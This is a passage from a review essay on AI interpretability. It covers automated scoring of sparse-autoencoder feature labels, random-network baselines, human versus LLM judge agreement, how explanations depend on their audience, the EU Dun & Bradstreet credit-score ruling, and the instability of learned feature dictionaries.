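In detection, the version of the test described here, the judge evaluates whole excerpts. In fuzzing, the judge says whether the highlighted word activates the feature. The older method, simulation scoring, requires predicting how active the feature is at each word. Paulo and Belrose note that it is expensive and needs a fairly large language model.

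Scores from different versions of a test are not comparable, partly because the mix of excerpts differs. *SAEBench* (2025), a widely used set of tests, has 14 excerpts per feature, ten chosen at random and four chosen because they activate the feature. If no random excerpt activates the feature, a judge that always answers "none" will be right on 10 of the 14 excerpts, or 71%. The same judge would score 50% on a test with equal numbers of active and inactive excerpts.

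### High scores for untrained networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, asked whether a network has to learn anything for its features to score well. Transformers are the type of network behind most current language models. The researchers used the Pythia family, with sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained sparse autoencoders on several versions of each network:

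- the normal trained network
- the network at the start of its training, when its parameters were still random
- the trained network with all its parameters replaced by random numbers of a similar size
- the same randomized network, but with the trained word embeddings left in place
- a control, in which the trained network received new random numbers in place of a word's embedding each time the word appeared

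Heap and colleagues sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. Llama 3.1 70B wrote the labels and then acted as the judge in the fuzzing test. The researchers plotted how well it separated correct from incorrect highlights. The curves for trained and random networks were close together, and both were far from the control, where the researchers expected labels to work no better than chance. Other common measures of autoencoder quality were also broadly similar for both kinds of network.

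A random network can produce readable features because a given word always enters it as the same list of numbers. The network scrambles those numbers, but an autoencoder can still recognize the word from the result. In one untrained network, a feature was active on the word "papers," and its label included the explanation that "papers" often refers to academic papers or court documents. Another feature, from a randomized network, was active on "small."

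To measure how tied a feature was to particular words, Heap and colleagues computed the entropy

*H* = −Σ *p*(*t*) log *p*(*t*)

where *p*(*t*) is the share of the feature's total activity that falls on *t*, a word or piece of a word. *H* is zero if the feature responds to only one such item, and grows as its activity spreads over more of them. In trained networks, entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract things. In random networks it tended to stay low. When a feature of a random network did respond to many different words, its label usually scored worse. Some features of the largest trained network had both high entropy and high scores, but the average score hid this difference.

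Heap and colleagues conclude that high average scores are not enough to show that researchers have found complex, learned computations, because the scores may reflect simpler structure in the text or the network's design. They don't claim that autoencoders find nothing extra in trained networks. They recommend comparing every result with one from a random network.

In a related check, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept a trained language model and restricted the autoencoder instead. In one version, each feature's direction had to stay within 37 degrees of a random starting point, which is a fairly loose restriction. This autoencoder's average score was 0.88, against 0.90 for a normal one, on a test where the feature was active in half the excerpts. In a stricter version, the directions that determine which texts activate each feature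 were chosen at random and kept fixed, and only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7. The researchers describe their work as a criticism of how autoencoders are evaluated, not a verdict against autoencoders.

The labels can still be right despite these results. The "papers" label, for example, is readable and correctly predicts when the feature is active. But a good score means only that the label fits a pattern in the texts that activate the feature. Such a pattern can exist without training, so the score is not evidence that the network learned a concept of papers.

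### Do people and language models agree?

A language model is a useful substitute for human judges only if its judgments match theirs. Several recent studies had people and models judge the same material. Paulo and Belrose compared the two on the intruder test, and *C²R* had people repeat the whole process of writing a label and predicting from it.

*RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) studied "experts," parts of a language model that are active for only some words. Judges read a description of an expert and decided whether a text matched it. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025), judges matched a feature's description to one of three sets of texts. *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026) compared a language model with a panel of psychologists, who decided which candidate features were valid.

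| Study | Material | Human judges | Agreement between people and model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | 56 features | The researchers themselves | Correlation of 0.84 between scores |
| *C²R* | 30 features, 450 predictions per person | Three people | 97.3% of predictions, correlation of 0.74 between scores |
| Lasy and colleagues | 150 texts, 25 experts | Two per text | 85.7% of texts |
| *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* | 100 features | Three graduate students | The model passed a statistical test for replacing a human annotator |
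| *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* | 723 candidate features | Three psychologists | About 70% of candidates |

Percentages like these can be misleading, because judges often agree by coincidence when most answers are the same. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed rate of agreement and *p*ₑ is the rate expected by chance, given how often each judge answers yes. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The two people in the study by Lasy and colleagues agreed on 80.7% of the texts, but their κ was only 0.49, which implies that they would have agreed on about 62% by chance. Between people and the language model, κ was 0.60. The model agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other, but the agreement between people was not very high.

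Easy cases probably also explain the gap between the two figures for *C²R*. In the test about round shapes, nine of the 15 excerpts mention nothing round, so almost any judge would reject them. The correlation between scores, which ranged from 0.63 to 0.86 depending on the person, is more informative.

The psychologists disagreed with their model much more. The model accepted 286 candidates and the psychologists accepted 138, with 103 in common, so the psychologists rejected almost two-thirds of what the model accepted. These counts give a κ of about 0.31. The researchers still used the model to reduce the workload, but had a psychologist check its labels and sent uncertain cases to all three psychologists. One study can't establish a general pattern, but language models would plausibly be better at matching words to a label than at making judgments that depend on professional training.

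Paulo and Belrose found that people usually scored features as more interpretable than the language model did. They take this as a good sign because it suggests that the model isn't relying on convoluted patterns that people can't see. Their human sample was very small, though. On 40 features with only three to five tests each, two people's scores correlated at 0.87, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores correlated at 0.86 with one person's and 0.69 with the other's.

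### How the verdict depends on the test

A score measures how well particular judges did on a particular task with particular examples. In a study by Paulo and Belrose, people averaged 65% on the intruder test, while the small model Llama 3.1 8B scored only 27%, not far above guessing. People reached 78% when the excerpts came from the top tenth of a feature's activity. A language model's scores on the detection test had a correlation of only 0.50 with people's scores on the intruder test for the same features, so a feature that does well on one test may do badly on another.

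The choice of examples also affects which label looks right. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes a feature that a language model had labeled as expressions of knowledge about technology and troubleshooting. The paper's system proposed other labels and wrote new texts to test them, including texts that should not activate the feature. These tests showed that the feature mainly responded to informal French. A test with only the original kind of examples and unrelated random texts could easily have missed this, because the troubleshooting label would separate the two groups fairly well.

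They also report that a revised label beat the original for 64% to 83% of features, depending on the language model. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the system could make up to four revisions. If all five labels were equally good, one of the revisions would score highest 80% of the time by chance. The French example is more convincing because it shows what the original label missed.

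The people who judge explanations in studies rarely represent everyone who might need one. *Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation of the Quality of Machine Learning* (2025) compared language models with people as judges of explanations, and its 38 human participants were mainly researchers and students. Their judgments may be a poor guide to what a loan applicant would understand.

### When is a usability test enough?

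One could object that Cope and McBurney, by demanding a formal procedure, hold explanations to a higher standard than anyone applies to other products. Designers test road signs, medicine labels and software on people without a formal definition of readability, and a sign that drivers read correctly is good enough.

This reply works when researchers know that the audience and the task will stay the same. For example, a hospital could test the model that grades arthritis using 10 variables radiologists already know. It could recruit radiologists from its own staff, show them the model's concepts for a random sample of new x-rays, and count how often they correctly predict the model's grade. If they do well, the hospital has good reason to use those concepts with those radiologists. This test matches Fürnkranz and colleagues' definition of comprehensibility, which also ties the result to a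 task and to cases drawn from it.

The hospital could not infer from the result whether patients understand the same 10 concepts, or whether the radiologists could use them to work out why the model fails on images from a new scanner. It could run more tests, but it would have to know about the new audience or task first.

Public collections of feature labels are harder to test because their creators can't know who will use them or for what. Someone might look up a label to understand a single output, while a safety auditor might rely on it to search for behavior nobody has seen before. No sample of past cases represents the cases the auditor is worried about. A favorable rating from a language model adds little unless researchers have compared the model's ratings with those of the people who will use the labels, because language models may treat words as equivalent when people don't.

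The reply also depends on researchers running usability tests. Moshkovitz and colleagues found that only 11% of the papers in their review included a user study. Of the researchers and practitioners they surveyed, 11.8% had tested their explanations on users, and 44.1% said that not knowing how to check an explanation's quality was a problem. Moshkovitz and colleagues argue for studies tied to specific tasks and users, which would at least show whether a domain works for its intended users.

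## Why is a domain interpretable to some people and in some settings only?

People differ in which words they know and in what they can do with the words they share. Suppose we explain the model's arthritis grade for a knee x-ray by saying that the model found osteophytes. A radiologist knows that these are bone spurs, but many patients have never seen the word. Writing "bone spurs" instead helps, but a patient may still be unable to find one on the x-ray or judge whether a small one should raise the grade. The radiologist can do both, so she learns much more from the same terms.

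### Five people sorting the same heatmaps

People can divide up a model's behavior differently even when they see the same pictures and instructions. In *Interactive Naming for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, Hamidi-Haines, Qi and colleagues (2018) studied a network that recognizes bird species. They trained small add-on networks that reproduced its score for each species from five features instead of 4,096. For each photograph, they kept the features that supplied 90% of the evidence for the species and made a heatmap of the part of the picture behind each feature. Five annotators then sorted the heatmaps for 12 species into groups that made sense to them and named the groups.

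The annotators largely agreed about which heatmaps were meaningful. The most common outcome was that all five named a heatmap, and the second most common was that none did. For most species, each annotator left roughly 20% to 40% of the heatmaps unnamed.

To compare two people's groups, the researchers paired each group from one person with at most one from the other, choosing pairs to maximize the number of shared heatmaps. On average, 78% of the heatmaps that both people had named fell into paired groups. The figure was 96% for the red-winged blackbird but only 69% for the mallard. The average rose to 91% when one group could match several, as when one person's "wing" covered another's "open wing" and "body."

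The names matched less well than the groups. Within the paired groups, 57% of the heatmaps had names with the same meaning, such as "beak" and "nose." Two annotators therefore put a heatmap into corresponding groups with equivalent names somewhat less than half the time. A looser standard that also matches "wing" with "wing and eye" raises the 57% to 98%, but those two names differ on whether the network used the eye.

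Hamidi-Haines and colleagues conclude that the word labels are not exactly consistent and "should not be trusted," although they are optimistic about developing a common set of concepts. Five people is a very small sample, and some of the disagreement may come from different labeling habits. For example, one annotator might name a heatmap after its brightest spot, while another also considers the dimmer areas.

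### One word, several concepts

More consistent labels would still not guarantee that readers have the same concept in mind. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) looked for hidden differences in what people mean by common nouns. They gave each of 1,799 people in the United States one target word, the name of either an animal or a politician. People given "finch" answered 36 questions, such as whether a finch is more similar to a whale or a penguin. Each question appeared twice, and people gave the same answer 88% of the time, so most of them were not guessing.

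The researchers then grouped people with similar answers, using a statistical model that keeps the number of groups small but adds one when answers differ too much to fit the existing groups. The model accounted for how often people contradicted themselves, so that careless answers would not be counted as separate concepts. With about 90 people per word, the researchers found 5 to 13 concepts for each animal word and 9 to 19 for each politician's name.

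A larger sample would probably contain more. To estimate how many, Marti and colleagues borrowed a method that ecologists use to count species they have not yet seen. Its basic form is

*S* + ((*n* − 1)/*n*) × *f*₁² / (2*f*₂)

where *S* is the number of concepts found among *n* people, *f*₁ is the number of concepts that only one person holds, and *f*₂ is the number that exactly two people hold. Many one-person concepts suggest that others remain undiscovered. If 90 people had eight concepts between them, with three held by one person and one held by two, the estimate would be about 12. A refined version of this formula gave between 5 and 50 concepts per word, and Marti and colleagues put the typical number at ten to thirty or more.

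Some concepts are much more common than others, so two people may still be likely to share one. The chance that two random people had the same concept of an animal ranged from about 14% to 70%, depending on the word. For politicians, it ranged from 13% to 33%. People tended to expect about two-thirds of others to agree with their answer, even on questions where almost nobody did.

In a second experiment, 1,000 people answered yes-or-no questions about features, such as whether a finch is smart. The number of concepts was similar to that in the first experiment. Most people agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but they disagreed about whether seals are graceful. They may differ in what they mean by "graceful" as much as in what they mean by "seal."

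Two people who disagree about whether a penguin is more like a chicken or a whale would presumably still point to the same birds at a zoo, so an explanation that a model detected a penguin is fairly unlikely to be misunderstood. Such disagreements matter more when readers draw further conclusions, for example by expecting the model to treat similar animals alike. They matter most for words like "graceful" or "sporty," where people disagree about which things the word applies to.

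People overestimate how widely others share their concepts, so an explainer and an explainee may both sincerely say they understand a term even when they mean different things by it. A researcher therefore can't detect the mismatch by asking them whether they understand it.

### Technical background

People can read the same explanation differently depending on their training. Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2024), in *The Who in XAI*, cite an ethnographic study of how people at work read a model's accuracy score. Business analysts took the score as a measure of whether the model was good or bad overall, while data scientists also saw information about the kinds of errors it made, such as false alarms and missed cases.

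Ehsan and colleagues ran an experiment with 96 students from a university AI course and 83 people with no background in AI or programming. Everyone watched videos of three robots fetching supplies across a field of boulders and lava. The robots moved identically but explained their actions differently. One gave reasons in English, one only stated its next action, and one displayed Q-values, which are numbers estimating how good each possible action was. Nobody told the participants what the numbers meant or which action each one belonged to.

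Both groups liked the robot that gave reasons, but they differed on the other two. The AI students had about twice the other group's odds of ranking the number robot higher, while the people without AI training were more favorable to the robot that stated its actions. The AI students found the numbers less understandable than the plain statements but rated the number robot as more intelligent.

The participants' comments suggest why. *Explainability Pitfalls* (Ehsan and Riedl, 2021) reports that people with AI training associated numbers with logical thinking and expected to be able to act on them later. Some people without that training took the numbers' "cryptic incomprehensibility" as a sign of intelligence. The rankings measure impressions rather than understanding, and the numbers were practically unreadable for everyone because they had no labels. The experiment shows that training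 can make people more confident in terms they can't read.

*Man, Machine, and Masterpiece* (2026) describes how participants reacted to a system that assigned made-up numbers to contributions to an artwork. Academic artists knew that the numbers were invented and criticized them for that reason. Another group assumed that the researchers knew what they were doing and that the numbers meant something. The artists appeared to be more skeptical because they knew more about AI.

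In a larger experiment, people who reported more experience with AI understood a model no better than other participants. Nimmo, Constantinides and colleagues (2024), in *User Characteristics in Explainable AI*, asked 149 people to review comments that a model had classified as toxic or non-toxic. LIME highlighted the ten words that mattered most in each comment. The participants then took a 15-point test of how the system worked. Older people scored somewhat lower, by about two points for a 30-year difference in age. People who rated higher on openness, a personality trait, also scored somewhat lower. Age and personality together explained only about 11% of the variation in test scores.

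Nimmo and colleagues suggest that lay users may be much more alike than different, and they question the effort to tailor explanations to individuals. Their study is good evidence that not every difference between people matters. But it could not compare novices with experts, because participants rated their own experience between 1 and 6 out of 10, with an average of about 3. The explanations also consisted of English words, and all participants had to be fluent in English. An experiment with a technical vocabulary might have found larger differences.

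Even a format known for being easy to read can mislead people without the right training. Sokol and Vogt (2023), in *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains*, cite a study in which people had to name a decision tree's most important input from a diagram of the tree. They tended to choose the input that the tree splits on first, which is not necessarily the most important. Sokol and Vogt argue that calling a model "transparent" assumes an observer with the background to follow it.

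### Roles

Explainees differ in more than their knowledge. *Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) sorts people into six roles according to their relationship to a machine-learning system, because this relationship affects what they want from an explanation. A loan application can illustrate these roles.

| Role | What the person does | In a loan application |
|---|---|---|
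| Creator | Builds or owns the system | The lender's developers or an outside company |
| Operator | Enters data and receives the output | Staff who deal with customers |
| Executor | Makes the decision | Senior staff who set the lending rules |
| Decision-subject | Lives with the decision | The applicant |
| Data-subject | Supplied personal data for training | Earlier applicants |
| Examiner | Audits or investigates the system | A regulator or ombudsman |

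A developer wants to improve the model, so she may need to know how it works internally. An applicant wants to challenge the decision or learn how to get a different one next time. These goals can conflict. Tomsett and colleagues note that a lender may worry that applicants who understand the system too well will game it.

The roles can also overlap. A driver who uses a route-planning app operates it, chooses the route and is affected by the result. A person can change roles too, as when a loan officer applies for a loan herself. She knows the same terms as before but has different questions.

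### The contrast behind a question

A request for an explanation usually includes an unstated comparison. *Reviewing the Need for Explainable Artificial Intelligence (xAI)* (2020) lists this among the basic features of human explanation: people ask why one thing happened instead of another. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen built a theory of explanation on this idea in *The Scientific Image* (1980). He treats an explanation as an answer to a why-question, and a why-question as having three parts:

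*Q* = ⟨*P*, *X*, *R*⟩

*P* is the fact in question. *X* is the contrast class, a set of alternatives that includes *P*. *R* is a relevance relation, which determines what kind of consideration counts as an answer. A direct answer has the form "*P*, in contrast to the other members of *X*, because *A*," where *A* stands in relation *R* to *P* and *X*.

Suppose a model refused Maria a loan. She may want to know why it refused her when it approved her brother, who has the same income. The answer has to mention a difference between them, perhaps her shorter credit history. If she asks why it refused her this year after approving her last year, a short credit history can't be the answer, because hers is longer now, but a new debt might be. A vocabulary that describes applicants only as they are today could be enough to answer her question about her brother but not the one about last year.

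The relevance relation can change even when the contrast stays the same. In one of van Fraassen's examples, a father asks his teenage son why the porch light is on. The son replies that the switch is closed and electricity is reaching the bulb. The father understands every word, but he wanted an answer like "because we're expecting company." An electrician who asked the same question might have wanted the son's answer. Similarly, an engineer who asks why a model refused a loan may want to know about a faulty input, while a lawyer wants to know whether the model relied on something the law forbids.

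Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected in *Van Fraassen on Explanation* (1987) that this theory puts no limits on *R*. If any relation can count as relevance, almost any true statement can explain any fact. Someone could define a relation under which the position of the planets explains Maria's refusal. The same problem arises for anyone who says only that interpretability depends on context. A useful account must also say which contexts and standards are legitimate. For a loan decision, which ones are legitimate presumably depends on what the applicant has a right to know.

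*Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms* (2021) summarizes an earlier experiment with a text classifier. Explanations of why the classifier gave its answer suited people when they had expected that answer. When the answer surprised them, neither this type of explanation nor a counterfactual one, which describes what would have led to a different answer, seemed appropriate. The counterfactual explanation should have helped, because surprised people presumably had a contrasting answer in mind. Identifying the contrast may therefore be necessary for a good explanation but not sufficient.

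### Skills and settings

One could accept everything van Fraassen says and still deny that context affects interpretability. The father understood his son's answer even though it was useless to him, and usefulness is separate from interpretability.

Henk de Regt's *Understanding Scientific Understanding* (2017) gives a reason to think that context also affects understanding. De Regt, a philosopher of science, ties the intelligibility of a theory to whether scientists can use it. One of his tests is whether they can see the theory's characteristic consequences without exact calculation. For example, someone who pictures a gas as moving molecules can see that heating it in a closed container will raise the pressure, because faster molecules hit the walls harder. Someone who knows only the equations and can't reason with them would fail this test.

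On de Regt's view, a theory's intelligibility depends partly on the theory and partly on the skills of the scientists who use it, which depend on their training and their period. One of his historical cases is Newton's theory of gravity. Some of Newton's contemporaries, such as Christiaan Huygens, found it unintelligible that bodies could attract each other across empty space. Later physicists became used to reasoning in this way, although the theory's basic claim had not changed.

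De Regt's test of whether a scientific theory is intelligible is easy to adapt to explanations of machine-learning models. A set of terms would be intelligible to a person in a setting if she could use it there to anticipate roughly what the model will do. A radiologist with half an hour at her desk may be able to work out how ten measurements affect a grade. In an emergency room with a minute per patient, she might manage only two or three, even though she knows what all ten mean. Testing her at her desk would therefore overestimate what she can understand in the emergency room.

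This is close to a simulation test, which suggests that such tests should reproduce the time pressure and tools of the real setting. It can also separate the two effects of context. If a person can predict the model's behavior but doesn't care about the answer, the only problem with the explanation is relevance. If she can't predict it in the time available, the terms aren't interpretable to her in that setting.

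### A credit score before the EU's highest court

These problems arise in law because people have a legal right to explanations they can understand. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice's judgment in case C-203/22, concerns a customer known as CK. A mobile phone company in Austria refused her a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as not creditworthy enough in an automated assessment. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, entitled her to "meaningful information about the logic involved."

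The agency told her only that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting." The score it sent her even showed very good credit. An Austrian court appointed an expert to determine what the agency had to disclose to her. The expert's list included her personal data, the mathematical formula behind the score, the value she received for each factor, and the exact ranges within which different data produce the same value.

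The Court of Justice held that the agency has to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied in such a way that CK can understand which of her personal data it used. The agency has to do this however complex the calculation is. "The mere communication of a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm" does not meet the requirements, and neither does a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The court suggested that telling her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result could be enough.

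Under this standard, the explanation must be intelligible, faithful to what the agency "actually applied," and useful to CK for contesting the decision. The court found a similar mix in the law's wording. The Dutch word for "meaningful" means something like "useful," the Romanian word emphasizes relevance, and the English and German words can mean either intelligible or valuable. The court decided that these meanings complement each other.

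But the judgment provides no test of intelligibility. It refers to what "the data subject can understand" without specifying whether this means CK herself or an ordinary person in her position, or how a lower court should determine what that person can understand. The GDPR calls for particularly clear language when the reader is a child, but the judgment doesn't discuss other differences between readers. It is also slightly unclear what she has to understand. The Court of Justice's press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), refers to which data the agency used "and how they have been used," but the corresponding sentence in the judgment mentions only which data.

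The court's suggestion also leaves the choice of domain open. The expert mentioned date of birth, address and sex as examples of the data. "You would have passed if you were ten years older" is easy to understand, but CK can't change her age. She might still use the statement to argue that the agency discriminates against young people. A statement about her address would be relevant to a different argument. The agency decides which changes to mention, unless a court tells it otherwise.

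A statistician hired by CK to check the score would probably learn more from the rejected formula and the ranges than from a few examples of changes. The Austrian court thought that checking the accuracy of the agency's account would require the information on the expert's list. If the agency considers any of that information a trade secret, the Court of Justice requires it to give the information to a court or regulator, which then decides how much CK may see. The same case can therefore involve a short explanation for the customer and a technical one for an official.

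Lawyers may not see the lack of a formal test as a defect. Courts regularly apply words like "reasonable" without one, and a judge who reads an explanation and hears from the person who received it can often tell whether it was clear. This works for settling a dispute about one customer, but it is less helpful to a credit agency that has to write explanations for thousands of customers before anyone complains.

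### Is it enough to name the audience?

A domain that only some people can interpret may not be a problem if the explainer states whom it is meant for, just as shops label coats by size. Formal definitions that take a description of the user as an input rely on the same idea. The results of Nimmo and colleagues suggest that a few broad categories of user might be enough.

Like the case for usability tests, this reply works for a single, known and stable audience. Many explanations don't have one.

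Some explanations have a mixed audience. Tomsett and colleagues found it hard to say who makes the decision when a system recommends a medical treatment. The doctor acts on the advice and is responsible for it, but the patient ultimately chooses. Because they have to discuss the recommendation with each other, they need one explanation that both understand.

The explainer could produce two versions, one in technical terms and one in everyday terms. If every technical term has exactly one everyday equivalent, as "osteophyte" has "bone spur," the second version is just a translation. If the simpler version merges several terms, it can change the explanation. In the earlier example of a lender's model, merging savings and the guarantor into "financial backing" reduced the credit for having a job from 8 points to 6. A loan officer with the detailed version and an applicant with the simple one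 would disagree about how much the job mattered, even though both sets of numbers were calculated correctly. Someone who noticed the problem could avoid it by adding up the detailed scores.

In other cases, the explainer doesn't know who the audience will be. Researchers often proceed as if the audience doesn't matter. *Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research* (Peters and Carman, 2024) reviewed 206 studies in which people evaluated explanations of AI decisions. Most tested only Western participants but drew conclusions about people in general.

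Peters and Carman doubt such conclusions because of psychological experiments in which people from countries such as the United States tended to explain behavior by a person's beliefs or character. People from countries such as India, China and Saudi Arabia more often mentioned social norms or circumstances. Most explanations of AI models resemble the first kind, since they describe what happened inside the model. Users in the second group of countries might prefer an explanation that refers to the system's task or the rules it has to follow. Peters and Carman found no study that had tested this, so it remains a plausible guess. They also warn against treating everyone in a country as alike. When a system has users around the world, describing them as "the general public" is too vague to show that a domain will work for them.

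An audience can also change after the explainer has identified it. Ehsan and colleagues cite research on data science students who began to see the world differently as they learned to work with algorithms and numbers. In the bird study, annotators could move heatmaps between groups and merge groups as they worked, because people often don't recognize a concept until they have seen several examples. A description of an annotator's vocabulary written at the start of the session might have been out of date by the end.

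An explanation can change what a person is able to interpret. *A multi-component framework for the analysis and design of explainable artificial intelligence* (2020) describes a BBC interview in which a reporter asked the physicist Richard Feynman why magnets repel each other. Feynman replied that the right answer depended on what the reporter already knew, and that any answer could lead to further questions. Each answer would add to the reporter's knowledge, so the next could use terms he would not have understood at the start.

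An explainer can keep up with gradual changes in what an audience understands by retesting the audience periodically. This is harder if people learn at different speeds, because their knowledge diverges even if it was similar at the start. A patient with arthritis may know what an osteophyte is by her third appointment, while the next patient is hearing the word for the first time.

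## Can the vocabulary be learned instead of chosen in advance?

An explanation can use terms its readers don't already know, because people can learn new ones. Researchers have proposed several ways to avoid choosing a vocabulary in advance. One is to extract it from the model itself. Another is to rely on capable models and people coming to share the same concepts, which would leave little to choose. A third is to coin new words for the concepts they don't share.

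### Training the same dictionary twice

Sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for extracting a vocabulary, learn a dictionary of features from a model's activations. Many researchers hoped these would be the features the model really uses. If they were, training an autoencoder twice should produce roughly the same dictionary.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that the features an autoencoder learns depend on the random seed, which sets its starting parameters. They trained two autoencoders with 32,768 features each on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model, using the same text in the same order and changing only the seed.

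Two dictionaries can hold the same features in different orders, so Paulo and Belrose paired each feature in one with exactly one in the other, choosing the pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They did this twice, once using the direction that determines when a feature is active and once using the direction the feature adds to the rebuilt activation. A feature counted as shared if both pairings matched it to the same feature and both similarities were at least 0.7, which corresponds to an angle of at most 46 degrees.

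By this standard, the two dictionaries shared only 42% of their features. For Llama 3 8B, a larger model with a dictionary of about 131,000 features, the figure was 30%. Across nine seeds, about 35% of a dictionary's features appeared in none of the other eight dictionaries. Larger dictionaries overlapped less, and longer training increased the overlap. Autoencoders that penalize large coefficients, like those of Cunningham and colleagues, overlapped more than newer ones that allow a fixed number of active features.

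Shared features had better labels on average, but many unshared features were readable too. For example, one dictionary had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 out of 1 on a detection test. The feature matched to it in the other dictionary responded to characters embedded in longer words, and their similarity was only 0.10. Anyone who had trained only the second autoencoder would probably have missed the citation feature.

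In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more favorable results from a larger experiment. They trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 with different seeds and looked for each feature of one dictionary in the others. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of them. Roughly half of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the dictionaries, and about a tenth in 5% or fewer. These figures aren't directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's, because Gerasimov and colleagues studied a different model and compared only one of each feature's two directions.

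The features that reappeared also contributed more to the autoencoder's reconstruction of activations and to GPT-2's predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues removed some of them and, separately, four times as many unstable features, which are active less often. Removing the unstable features still had much less effect. The unstable features also tended to concern superficial patterns. Their labels mentioned substrings 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable features.

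The unstable features together cover nearly the same region of activation space whatever the seed, so they are not just noise. Each autoencoder divides that region differently, just as you can describe the same rectangles by width and height or by area and proportions. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this effect with 100 artificial features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Autoencoders found the other 80 almost every time, but those in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

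Checking whether features reappear across seeds also reveals a problem that label scores miss. Heap and colleagues had found that features of random networks can get good labels. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random parameters, features could still get high label scores, but few reappeared from one seed to the next.

More training data makes the learned features more consistent, up to a point. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) took dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 2B trained on less data and compared them with one trained on 500 million tokens (words or pieces of words). Only 2% of features matched closely after 5 million tokens, and 29% did after 50 million. Yet the autoencoders trained on little data rebuilt activations almost as well, and their labels sometimes scored higher. Good reconstruction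 and good labels therefore don't show that a second researcher would find the same features. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the share of unstable features leveled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens, so more data doesn't seem to remove the problem entirely.

### Splitting and merging features

A researcher also has to choose the size of the dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether some size gives a "canonical" dictionary, one that is unique and complete and whose features can't be broken down further. They studied eight dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features for the smallest GPT-2.

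The researchers compared two dictionaries by inserting features from the larger one into the smaller one. A feature that adds new information improves the reconstruction, while one that repeats information makes it worse because the autoencoder adds the same thing twice. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure." Inserting features like these tended to improve the reconstruction, so the smallest dictionary was incomplete.

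Most of the remaining features represented the same information differently. Some features split as the dictionary grows. In earlier work, a feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, became three features in a larger dictionary, including one for letters and one for digits. Other features merge, which Leask and colleagues explain with an invented example. Suppose a network represents three colors and three shapes. A dictionary with six features can represent a blue square by activating "blue" and "square." With nine features, it can have one for each combination and activate only "blue square." Training rewards the second solution because it is sparser, even though it adds no information.

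They then trained another autoencoder on the features of a large dictionary, to see whether those features had parts. The feature for Albert Einstein broke down into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words starting with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of a feature's parts, a language model picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts explained only 55% of the variation among features.

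Leask and colleagues conclude that no single size is correct and that researchers should pick one that suits their task. Researchers therefore still choose the domain, but they now do so by choosing settings.

How much this matters depends on what the dictionary is for. It isn't a problem for readers that "Einstein" has parts, since they know who Einstein was and would probably prefer his name to a list of the parts. Missing features are a more serious problem, especially for safety audits. Paulo and Belrose mention the hope that a full list of features would let researchers verify that a model will never lie. But an auditor who finds no feature for lying in one dictionary can't conclude much, because training with another seed or a larger dictionary might have produced one.

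Extracting a vocabulary from the model doesn't resolve either of Cope and McBurney's difficulties. A computer can check on its own whether a feature reappears, but this shows only that the feature is reproducible, which doesn't make it readable. Even a feature that appears in all 96 dictionaries needs a label that readers understand. Reappearance does give researchers a good reason to work on some features before others.

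### Two hypotheses about convergence

The natural abstraction hypothesis is that the structure of the world makes certain concepts useful to almost any mind that has to predict it, so very different minds should learn roughly the same concepts. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves a related result about two agents that make the same predictions about an environment but use different hidden variables. It gives conditions that guarantee a translation from one agent's variables to the other's. Roughly, a variable has to account for everything that separate parts of the environment have in common, and each part alone has to be enough to work out the variable's value.

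The bias of a bent coin approximately meets both conditions. Suppose someone flips the coin a thousand times on Monday and a thousand on Tuesday. Anyone who knows the bias learns nothing more about Tuesday's flips from Monday's, and either day's flips are enough to estimate the bias well. Wentworth and Lorell show that their result tolerates small errors of this kind, and that no weaker conditions would guarantee a translation without further assumptions.

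These conditions come closer than most proposals to a formal test that doesn't require describing the reader's vocabulary, because they concern the environment. But the theorem assumes that both agents make the same predictions, and a person and a superhuman chess program don't. It also guarantees only that a translation exists, not that a person could carry it out in her head. The theorem doesn't establish that everyday concepts like "sporty" meet the conditions, either.

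The Platonic representation hypothesis is about neural networks. Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that as networks become more capable, their internal representations converge toward a shared statistical model of reality, even if one network learns from pictures and another from text. Their main evidence came from pictures with captions. For each of *n* pairs, a researcher finds the *k* pictures that an image model places nearest to the picture and the *k* captions that a language model places nearest to the caption. The score is the average overlap,

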